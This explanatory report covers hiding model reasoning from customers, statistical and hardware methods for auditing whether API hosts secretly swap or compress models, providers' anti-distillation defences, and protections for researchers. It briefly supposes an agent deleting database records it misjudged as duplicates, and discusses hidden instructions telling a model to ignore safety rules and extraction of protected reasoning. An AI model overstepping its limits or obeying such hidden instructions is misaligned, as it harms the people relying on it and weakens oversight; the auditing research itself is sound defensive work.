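Hiding a model's reasoning harms safety most by making it harder for customers to supervise the model as it works. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents. For example, an agent with access to a company's database might plan, several steps ahead, to delete records it has mistaken for duplicates. Someone who could read its reasoning might stop the deletion instead of discovering it afterward from the agent's actions. O’Shei admits that reasoning isn't always reliable but says it often gives the first sign of trouble.

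No provider is known to have answered O'Shei directly. Providers' published reasons imply that readable traces would create a larger danger for people other than the customers who want to read them, by helping competitors build copies that may lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI's experiment gives this argument some support, since full traces improved the copy's performance on a test of exploiting software.

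The risk that someone will copy a model by training on its reasoning traces is a fair reason not to show them to everyone. It is a less convincing reason to refuse a known business that wants to supervise its own agent. That business needs the traces of a few tasks as they happen, while a copier needs a great many. Limiting the number of traces per account would not separate the two, because copiers spread their requests over thousands of accounts. Showing traces only to verified customers, under a contract that bans training on them, would be harder to abuse.

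Providers currently offer summaries in place of the full reasoning, and the geometry example shows how a summary can mislead. A summary written to read smoothly could easily leave out the sentence in which an agent justifies ignoring an instruction. An evaluator could measure how often this happens without publishing any reasoning. METR has already had access to an Anthropic model's reasoning before release. If it also had the summaries, it could report how often they omit something a supervisor would want to know.

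Panfilov and colleagues favour more openness on safety grounds, because many users reading a model's reasoning would notice problems that a small group of researchers might miss. They suggest that providers consider making the reasoning of older models readable again. Competitors would gain little from a model they have already matched. Users would learn less about the newest agents but could still study how earlier ones went wrong.

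## What auditors can still detect from text alone

Even if a provider hid its models' reasoning, returned no log-probabilities and sent every answer in one padded piece, auditors could still study the text of the answers. For less than a dollar, they can use a few hundred answers to check whether a host is serving the open model it advertises. This check often works even when the host swaps the model on only one request in ten. Text also reveals many changes in a closed model, but it gives only a rough idea of a model's size, is unreliable for detecting mild compression, and rarely shows why a model changed.

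### Ways to serve a different model

A host that serves Llama 70B in place of the 405B version runs a model with about a sixth of the parameters. A host can also compress the advertised model by storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts its memory use to a half or a quarter. Other hosts might retrain the model slightly or put hidden instructions before each prompt. Cai and colleagues note that some substitutions may be innocent, such as moving requests to a less busy version, but the customer still doesn't get what the provider advertised.

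A host can also send most requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. This saves less money but is much harder to detect, because most of the answers an auditor collects come from the advertised model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found apparent substitutions at "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't offer it. The paper identified 17 of these services, used in 187 academic papers, and audited three. At one, the model sold as GPT-4o mini answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score almost the same on GPQA, a test of hard science questions (43% for Qwen and 45% for GPT-4o mini), but differ clearly on a mathematics competition (3% and 14%). A customer who checked the service with science questions alone would probably not have noticed a difference.

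### What a statistical test can promise

A two-sample test compares answers from the suspect service with answers from a model the auditor trusts. The auditor assumes, as the null hypothesis, that both sets come from the same model, and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. If that probability is low enough, the auditor flags the service. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest services the test flags, and auditors usually aim for 5% or 1%. The test's power is the share of real model swaps it detects.

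Partial swaps are much harder to detect than full ones. Suppose a provider swaps the model on 10% of requests and an auditor collects 100 answers, about 10 of which come from the substitute. The auditor scores each answer by how odd it would be for the advertised model. Suppose also that scores for genuine answers average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for the substitute's answers average 1. A full swap would raise the average score of 100 answers by ten standard errors, but the partial swap raises it by only one. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor would catch the partial swap about a quarter of the time.

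The number of answers needed to catch 95% of such swaps is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{3.3}{\rho\,\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\rho$ is the share of requests swapped and $\delta$ is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations. In this example, a full swap takes 11 answers and a 10% swap takes about 1,100.

An auditor can often detect a partial swap more reliably by counting very odd answers than by averaging the oddness of all answers. Suppose 1% of the genuine model's answers and half of the substitute's are very odd. In 100 answers, an honest provider would produce one very odd answer on average, and a provider that used the substitute for a tenth of them would produce about six. An auditor who flagged any provider with four or more would wrongly accuse an honest one about 2% of the time and catch the swap about 85% of the time.

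### Early tests and their limits

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers position by position. They asked for continuations of 25 passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt matched. If $m_{PP}$ is the average number of matches between two trusted answers, $m_{QQ}$ the average between two answers from the service, and $m_{PQ}$ the average between one of each, the distance is

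$$D = m_{PP} + m_{QQ} - 2m_{PQ}$$

If answers from the same source match in 12 positions and answers from different sources match in 8, $D$ is 12 + 12 − 16 = 8. If the two sources are the same model, $D$ should be close to zero.

With about 250 answers, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect models that were compressed or that hid a watermark in their text. The researchers ran it on 31 endpoints that served Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them was about as far from Meta's original Llama as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used quantisation. Either its endpoints in the study were not quantised or the test missed the quantisation.

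Cai and colleagues got much weaker results from the same test. On three small models, it caught fewer than 20% of full swaps to an 8-bit copy. It did better on models with 70 billion parameters, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy, it flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. Software they trained to spot compressed copies did no better than chance, even after 10,000 answers from each version. The same kind of software can distinguish different companies' models with about 98% accuracy, so text still works well for detecting a switch to an entirely different model.

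In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test to be hard for a provider to recognise. Because asking the same question ten times looks suspicious, they sent 100 ordinary prompts from real chats, once each. For every prompt, they also generated 100 answers with their own copy of the model and ranked the service's answer among them by how unlikely its words were. An answer less likely than 97 of the 100 local ones gets a rank of 0.97. The ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service runs the model it claims to, but they tend to bunch together if it has substituted another.

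The researchers varied the share of swapped requests from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and a test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Swap | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit copy | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

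Both tests were nearly useless against 8-bit copies. This result and those from Cai and colleagues suggest that the 2024 figure of 77.4% was too high for mild compression. Hidden instructions change the text far more than mild compression does, so they are much easier to detect.

### Catching a swap on one request in ten

Honest hosts also differ in the temperature they choose (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens), in how strongly they discourage repetition, and in whether they add default instructions. An auditor who compares every host with one standard copy will wrongly accuse some honest ones, but may miss a partial swap after allowing for all these differences.

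Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, dealt with this by counting odd answers. They run their own copy of the advertised model over each answer and calculate

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ measures how surprising the model finds token $t$, $H_t$ is the surprise it would expect on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. They first choose the temperature at which the whole batch of scores centres on zero, which removes much of the effect of a host's settings. Then they count the answers with a $z$ above 3. If scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about one genuine answer in 740 would score that high. Real hosts produce more, so in one set of tests the alarm required more than five out of 200.

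The table gives detection rates for a 10% swap when the auditor sends ordinary requests and leaves the host's default settings in place.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from another host | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from the developer's platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model from the same family | 88% | 99% | 100% |
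| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Smaller model from the same family | 98% | 100% | 100% |

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a GPU. The researchers also tested 26 endpoints they presumed honest. The false-alarm rate was below 1% at nearly all of them and 6.9% at the worst. When they adjusted the two older tests to tolerate the same range of settings, neither detected the main 10% swaps with 200 requests.

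This is a large improvement, but the test never detected the previous version of Qwen on its developer's platform more than 7% of the time, even when that version received a quarter of requests. The same model was much easier to detect at another host, so the way a host runs a model can apparently hide a swap. The researchers also tested only artificial mixtures, and they judged the 26 endpoints free of swaps based on the hosts' own descriptions and a short check of their settings.

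### What to compare a closed model with

All these tests need a trusted copy of the advertised model, which outsiders can run for Llama or Qwen but not for Claude or GPT. Log-probabilities from a closed model would not fully replace a copy, even if the provider returned 20 per token. When Mei and colleagues limited their own scoring to the 20 most likely tokens, detection of one swap in long answers fell from 69% to 8%, because much of the evidence lay in tokens to which the advertised model gave very low probability.

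To check whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises, an auditor can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as figures so obscure that other models give different ones. The auditor keeps only the questions that the official model answers the same way each time, right or wrong, and then puts them to the reseller. Across 16 models, the method caught all 155 full swaps to a model in the same or a lower price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. Once the questions are ready, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

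Partial swaps were also harder for this method to detect. Even after two rounds of questions, it reached 95% detection only when the reseller sent 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of similar class.

In a field test of 28 endpoints on six resellers' platforms, Fang and colleagues flagged seven, six of which claimed to serve Claude. On one platform, the model sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the official model's answers on 47.9% of the questions, compared with 4.3% when the official model answered again. Seven resellers sold Opus at two prices, and the cheaper version failed at five of them, while the more expensive one failed at one. That pattern fits deliberate substitution, but the researchers treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

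Fang and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on other audits. Zhang and colleagues reported that 11 of 24 shadow endpoints failed LLMmap, a test that matches a model's answers to those of known models. In their controlled check, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints only 3% of the time. But when Fang and colleagues varied the instructions and temperature, LLMmap raised a false alarm in 19 of 30 honest trials, and Model Equality Testing did so in 29. Some of the 11 endpoints may therefore have been serving the right model with unusual settings.

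When the suspect is the developer itself, the only reference an outsider has is the model's past behaviour. Some of the French researchers who tracked log-probabilities have since developed a way to do this with text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts at which a model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal scores. At temperature $T$, the odds between the two tokens are

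$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

Suppose a model gives two words equal scores, and an update raises one of the scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds in favor of that word become 1.01 to one, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become about 22,000 to one. The model used to pick each word about half the time and now nearly always picks the same one, so a handful of answers is enough to reveal the change.

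The researchers find these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. On most of the commercial APIs they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They report that the method's accuracy is close to that of log-probability tracking and that it costs a thirtieth as much as other text-only methods. If the same saving applied to the earlier hourly text comparison, its annual cost would fall from $146 to about $5. Losing log-probabilities is therefore much less serious for anyone who only wants to detect changes. However, the auditor needs to set a very low temperature, and several of the endpoints that Mei and colleagues examined ignored that setting.

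### Size, precision and cause

A match with the reference is reasonably good evidence that a host is serving the advertised open model, and a shift from last month's answers is good evidence that something has changed. Text is much less useful for measuring a model. When Cai and colleagues asked models directly about their size or compression, they got reliable answers less than 5% of the time.

A model's knowledge gives a better clue to its size. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store the founding year of an obscure museum, and larger models can store more such facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models of known size on up to 1,400 factual questions and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For a closed model, the resulting estimate could be wrong by a factor of about three in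 either direction, so an estimate of 300 billion parameters could mean anything from about 100 billion to 900 billion. This method could expose a host that replaced a 405B model with an 8B one, but not one that replaced a 70B model with another half its size. A model that often refuses to answer would also look smaller than it is.

Changes in precision are even harder to detect. Text tests mostly miss 8-bit copies, and *API-TAIL* deliberately treats compressed versions as legitimate. This may not matter to many customers, since a change that doesn't show up in hundreds of answers probably does little harm to ordinary work. It matters more to someone who paid for full precision or needs to know that a safety test still applies.

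Auditors often cannot determine the cause of a difference from text. Model Equality Testing flagged a copy of Mistral on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, every time Zhu and colleagues ran the test. The service had been leaving out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the copy only 21% of the time. *API-TAIL* flagged another host in 79% to 99% of audits, although that host disclosed that it added its own instructions.

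Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three shadow API resellers. Yet LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The resellers may have changed its settings, cut its answers short, or sent some requests elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues say that performance alone can't establish which. Researchers who used these services for a medical study would have good reason to distrust their results but wouldn't know what had gone wrong.

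### Asking the provider for proof

A provider could settle some of these questions with hardware attestation, which Cai and colleagues favour. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside a chip. When the provider loads a model into the chip's sealed area, the system computes hashes of the software and the parameters, and the chip signs them with this key. A customer can verify the signature and compare the hashes with the expected ones. For Llama, anyone can compute the expected parameter hash from Meta's files, so even an 8-bit copy would fail the check.

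A closed model has no public files to compare the hash with, but the hash could still show that customers are getting the version an evaluator examined. Bucknall and colleagues wanted evaluators to be able to check this. The customer's software must also encrypt each prompt so that only the sealed area can read it. Otherwise the provider could get a signature from one machine and answer from another. The check doesn't cover hidden instructions unless the signed software includes them.

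Verifiable inference provides proof about each answer rather than about the machine that produced it. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider commits to a set of parameters and then proves that those parameters produced a given answer, without revealing them. Schemes such as TOPLOC need less computation. The provider sends a short code computed from the model's internal numbers, and a checker with the same model recomputes the numbers and tests whether they match the code, allowing for small differences between chips.

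| Method | What it costs | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Little on a busy chip, more on an idle one | The chip's manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Far too much for everyday use of large models | Nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound |
| Code from internal numbers | Little for the provider; the checker must run the model | Whoever holds the checker's copy |

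Cai and colleagues measured the attestation overhead on a single chip, so it may differ for a model that runs across many chips. The provider also keeps the machine in its own building, so the customer relies on the chip to resist tampering by the provider. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 zero-knowledge proof system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model, and in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead of such proofs for large language models as substantial.

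All three methods need the provider's cooperation, because only the provider can run the model in a sealed area or produce the proofs. An honest provider might offer them to win customers from cheaper rivals, but one that saves money by swapping models has a reason to refuse. Customers could infer something from a refusal only if enough of the provider's competitors had agreed. For now, auditors can test a provider's text without anyone's permission.

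## Whether providers' defences can tell an auditor from an attacker

Auditors can test a provider's text without permission, but they usually need an account to do it. A provider that mistakes an auditor for a competitor can refuse the requests, close the account, or answer with a different model. Current defences probably don't interfere with audits that need only a few hundred ordinary requests, because these attract little notice. The defences are much more likely to disrupt safety tests and studies of hidden reasoning, which need the same kinds of request that attackers send.

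### Why the two look alike

Anthropic's February report on distillation gives an example of the recurring prompts, a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt once, but Anthropic saw tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Many audits look like attacks on a smaller scale. A benchmark is a long list of similar questions about one skill. The Stanford researchers who looked for shared caches used two accounts to send hundreds of prompts made of random letters. Evaluators may ask a model to grade answers against a set of criteria, which Anthropic reported as part of DeepSeek's campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI tell developers to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, which could also describe a researcher who signs up to run a benchmark.

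Both groups also have reasons to avoid being recognised. A copier wants to keep their account. An auditor wants the answers that ordinary customers get, so they may use a new account and unremarkable prompts.

Total volume is the best way to tell an auditor from an attacker. MiniMax's campaign involved 13 million exchanges, while an audit for swapped models can take 200. But a provider sees only each account's volume until it works out which accounts belong together. In the July campaign against OpenAI, the average user sent about four requests, so an auditor who sends 200 is fifty times as active. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, but an auditor who pays for two accounts with one card also links them through a shared payment method.

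How much an audit resembles an attack depends on what it tests. The ratings below are estimates based on the published methods and defences.

| Audit | Resemblance to an attack | Defence most likely to interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly check of log-probabilities | Slight | Account bans, which interrupt the record |
| 200 ordinary requests, compared with a trusted copy | Slight | Few |
| Timing test for shared caches | Moderate, because of random text and linked accounts | Detection of coordinated accounts |
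| Benchmark in a sensitive field such as cybersecurity | Strong | Classifiers that refuse or reroute prompts |
| Comparison of hidden reasoning with its summary or the bill | Very strong | Classifiers and terms of use |

### A false-positive rate below 0.1%

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to catch attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the company puts the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks, below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the classifier would wrongly block 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

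That is a low rate for an ordinary customer, but it says little about auditors, who send a tiny share of all requests. If auditors send a share $a$ of the legitimate requests, the overall rate is

$$f = a f_A + (1-a) f_O$$

where $f_A$ is the rate for auditors and $f_O$ the rate for everyone else. Suppose auditors send 1,000 of the million requests. If the classifier blocks half of theirs and 0.04% of the rest, it makes about 900 mistakes, an overall rate of 0.09%. It could even block 999 of the auditors' requests and nobody else's, and the overall rate would still be below 0.1%. The real rate for auditors is probably nowhere near that bad, but Anthropic's figure can't rule it out.

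False alarms also add up over an audit. Accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier get stricter usage limits, according to 许. If the classifier flagged an auditor's requests no more often than anyone else's, a 200-request audit would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. If it flagged 5% of them, the auditor should expect ten false alarms and might then look like a persistent attacker.

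Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, in categories where it measures a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The charge is meant to make repeated extraction attempts expensive, but it hardly matters for an audit that costs 16 cents. The missing answers matter more because the classifier doesn't block requests at random, so a study of hidden reasoning would lose the answers to its most relevant requests first.

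Anthropic has at least acknowledged these drawbacks for honest customers, and says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic. OpenAI's November account of its defences gives no false-positive rate, 日本時事新聞 notes, so outsiders can't compare the two companies.

### Bans, identity checks and new accounts

OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a number that rose sharply over the summer. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of a campaign's start. Its 0.1% figure describes the classifier's decisions about requests and doesn't show how often Anthropic closes the wrong account.

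A mistaken ban is a nuisance for someone running a one-afternoon test, but it does more damage to a project that measures the same model every hour for months, because the record stops and the researcher may miss a change. Both companies share information about signs of distillation with other AI companies, so one provider's mistake might also lead another to suspect the same auditor.

Identity checks could reduce such mistakes. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most. Outside researchers would naturally apply through the same routes. A real university laboratory should be able to pass the checks, but it would no longer be anonymous.

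New accounts, the obvious way around this, face extra restrictions. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains that on several recent models, API accounts created since August 31 can't keep encrypted reasoning if they change the part of the conversation before it. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, and now applies the rule to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

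The rule blocks a common way of extracting reasoning, but it also interferes with a useful experiment. To find out what influenced a model, a researcher can change one earlier message and see whether the next answer changes. Anthropic's interface now returns an error after such an edit unless the researcher agrees to drop the affected reasoning. If the researcher agrees, Claude answers without that reasoning, so both the message and the available reasoning have changed. Anthropic accepts that editing conversations has legitimate uses and offers developers other ways to make common changes. These alternatives suit a company maintaining a product better than a researcher who wants to alter one sentence and keep everything else the same.

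### What the terms of use permit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, permit research and "model evaluation and benchmarking" within certain limits. They prohibit circumventing OpenAI's safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing", which they don't define. Auditors send prompts and read the answers both to check whether a model still solves the same algebra problems, which is presumably benchmarking, and to check whether it still refuses to help with a weapon, which sounds like safety testing.

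The policies also prohibit attempts to extract protected reasoning by gaining unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumventing safeguards. An auditor who estimates reasoning length from response times probably does none of these. Repeating the work of Panfilov and colleagues, who found users' passwords in encrypted reasoning, would almost certainly break the rule unless OpenAI agreed to it.

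There is no general exemption for research. OpenAI may make conditional, case-by-case exceptions for "specific partners", and customers can appeal if they think it has enforced a policy wrongly. An auditor who asks for an exception in advance gives up anonymity.

Services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now also need OpenAI's approval. Auditors have used such services to test many models through one account, so they could lose some coverage if OpenAI rejected a service. Customers might benefit if the requirement drove out resellers that serve a cheaper model under a better one's name, but OpenAI doesn't state in its policies that it will check for this.

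Terms of service restrain honest users most. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum reader GreaterWrong, argues that Anthropic's ban on building competing models effectively binds only those who care about complying. The same is true of a ban on safety testing. A university may cancel a study after its lawyers read the policy, but the ban won't deter someone who is already using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a model.

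According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, breaking a provider's terms is not theft in itself, but false identities and misrepresented credentials raise a more serious legal question because they could support a claim under US computer-fraud law. An auditor who registers under an invented name to avoid recognition may therefore take a larger legal risk than one who sends suspicious-looking prompts under their real name.

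Researchers may also distil models. In *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert calls distillation through closed APIs a long-standing grey area and says that the Olmo models, built at the nonprofit research institute Ai2, were distilled partly from closed models. OpenAI's policy depends on whether the new model is meant to replace OpenAI's own. Under that test, an auditor could probably train a small classifier to recognise GPT's writing, but a university that trains an open chatbot on GPT's answers might be in breach.

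### Answers altered without notice

Auditors who are refused or banned at least know that something has gone wrong. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less from them, a defence that gives auditors no such warning.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) demonstrated a method that changes how a model chooses its words, so that its reasoning still leads to correct answers but makes poor training material. In a talk about the work, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker described a setting at which the original model still got 80% of its answers right. A model trained on the altered reasoning scored about 45%, compared with 62% for one trained on ordinary reasoning. Most of the altered text looked normal, but computer code sometimes appeared in the middle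 of a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that copiers could get around the method, for example by filtering the text.

If a provider altered its answers this way, an auditor who tracked them over time could easily mistake the defence for a new model. Other alterations would distort benchmark scores. Suppose a model can answer 80% of a set of security questions and a weaker one can answer 50%. If the provider quietly sends half of the questions to the weaker model, the evaluator will record a score of about 65%, which is wrong for both models. Anyone who relied on that score would underestimate what an attacker could do with the stronger model if the attacker's requests escaped detection.

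Innocent customers would receive some of the altered answers. Suppose a provider handles a million legitimate requests and 10,000 attempts at distillation, and its classifier catches 90% of the attempts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the legitimate requests. The classifier flags 9,000 attempts and 1,000 legitimate requests, so one flagged request in ten is legitimate. Customers can complain if the provider refuses their requests, but they may never find out if it alters the answers.

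Serious distillers are better able to notice such defences than a graduate student with one account and no reference copy. The same advisory says that distillers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect them, and the student has nothing comparable.

No provider appears to have confirmed that it follows the agencies' advice. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, but it didn't explain how. The closest confirmed case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9. Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

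News accounts differ on what this safeguard covered. WinBuzzer (2026) describes it as a defence against distillation that could degrade or alter answers, whereas Anthropic called it a safeguard for "frontier LLM development". Anthropic disclosed the practice in general, but in either case customers could have received worse answers without being able to tell which of their requests it had affected.

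Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Like the false-positive rate, this average is misleading for researchers, because the safeguard targeted work on AI itself. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, warned that the safeguard could "silently damage all sorts of work, including some of my own". No researcher appears to have documented a result that it spoiled, but doing so would have been hard, since an altered answer can look like an ordinary mistake.

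A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic had a real reason to hide the safeguard, because visible safeguards may be easier to work around. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

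Even a recorded switch between models can complicate a benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how some independent evaluators tested Fable 5 through Claude Code. When a classifier sent a prompt to Opus 4.8, Claude Code recorded this in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. They could not have done so if the provider had kept no record that customers could see.

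Secret alteration may well waste a copier's money, but it also undermines other people's measurements. A provider that uses it at all should require much stronger evidence against an account than a single classifier's alarm. The provider could also notify affected customers once the warning is no longer much use to a copier, so that researchers can discard the results before relying on them.

### Protecting researchers and keeping out impostors

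*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024), the best-known proposal for protecting researchers, asks companies to make a legal and a technical commitment. Under the legal commitment, a company would not sue or threaten people who do good-faith research within its disclosure rules, would treat their work as authorised under computer-fraud law, and would waive any terms of use that prohibit it. Under the technical commitment, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also provide independent review of applications for access and a transparent appeals process, and restore accounts it closed by mistake.

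The right to have a banned account restored may help an uninvited auditor more than advance approval would. The auditor could stay anonymous during the test and come forward only after a ban, with a written method and a log of the requests. The ban would interrupt the work, and the provider would recognise the auditor afterwards, but the results collected before the ban would still show how the provider treats ordinary customers.

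In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed a broader system for reporting flaws, with standard report forms, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared channel for flaws that affect several companies. The weakness in encrypted reasoning blocks is a good example of why this would help. It affected three companies, which acted only after a second group of researchers reported it. Researchers already often practise coordinated disclosure, giving companies time to fix a problem before publishing it, as the Stanford team did with shared caches. This works well once someone has found a flaw, but it doesn't protect the account a researcher needs to find one.

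Companies have adopted only parts of these proposals. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed six developers and found that companies could still suspend researchers' accounts, that few had an adequate appeals process, and that legal risk might discourage research despite existing safe harbours. Companies also controlled their own access programmes and could favour research that suited their priorities. The review is over two years old, but OpenAI's current policies still rely on individual exceptions and appeals.

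Lawmakers have done less for uninvited researchers than for official auditors. Harrington and Vermeulen found that the EU's AI Act requires developers to test powerful models but doesn't set minimum conditions for outside research. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from very large online platforms. Two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used it to ask Microsoft for data, including data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. Such requests could reveal useful information about a product but don't protect anyone who tests a model through an API. In the United States, OpenAI supports a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract models' abilities.

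The main objection to a research exemption is that attackers would pose as researchers. Anthropic describes how people exploited educational and security-research accounts, which suggests that some attackers already have. An exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to abuse.

Verification combined with a limit on requests would be harder to exploit. If each verified institution could send 10,000 protected requests, MiniMax would have needed 1,300 institutions to cover its 13 million exchanges. Most of the audits described here would fit within that limit. Harrington and Vermeulen also recommend an access programme run by an independent mediator. The mediator could confirm that a researcher was genuine without telling the provider which account to watch. It would identify the account only if the provider moved to close it.

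The same limit would not protect hidden reasoning, because the 16,000 requests that OpenAI saw over two days in July would have fitted within the allowance of two institutions. Researchers who need reasoning traces would require a much smaller allowance or closer supervision.
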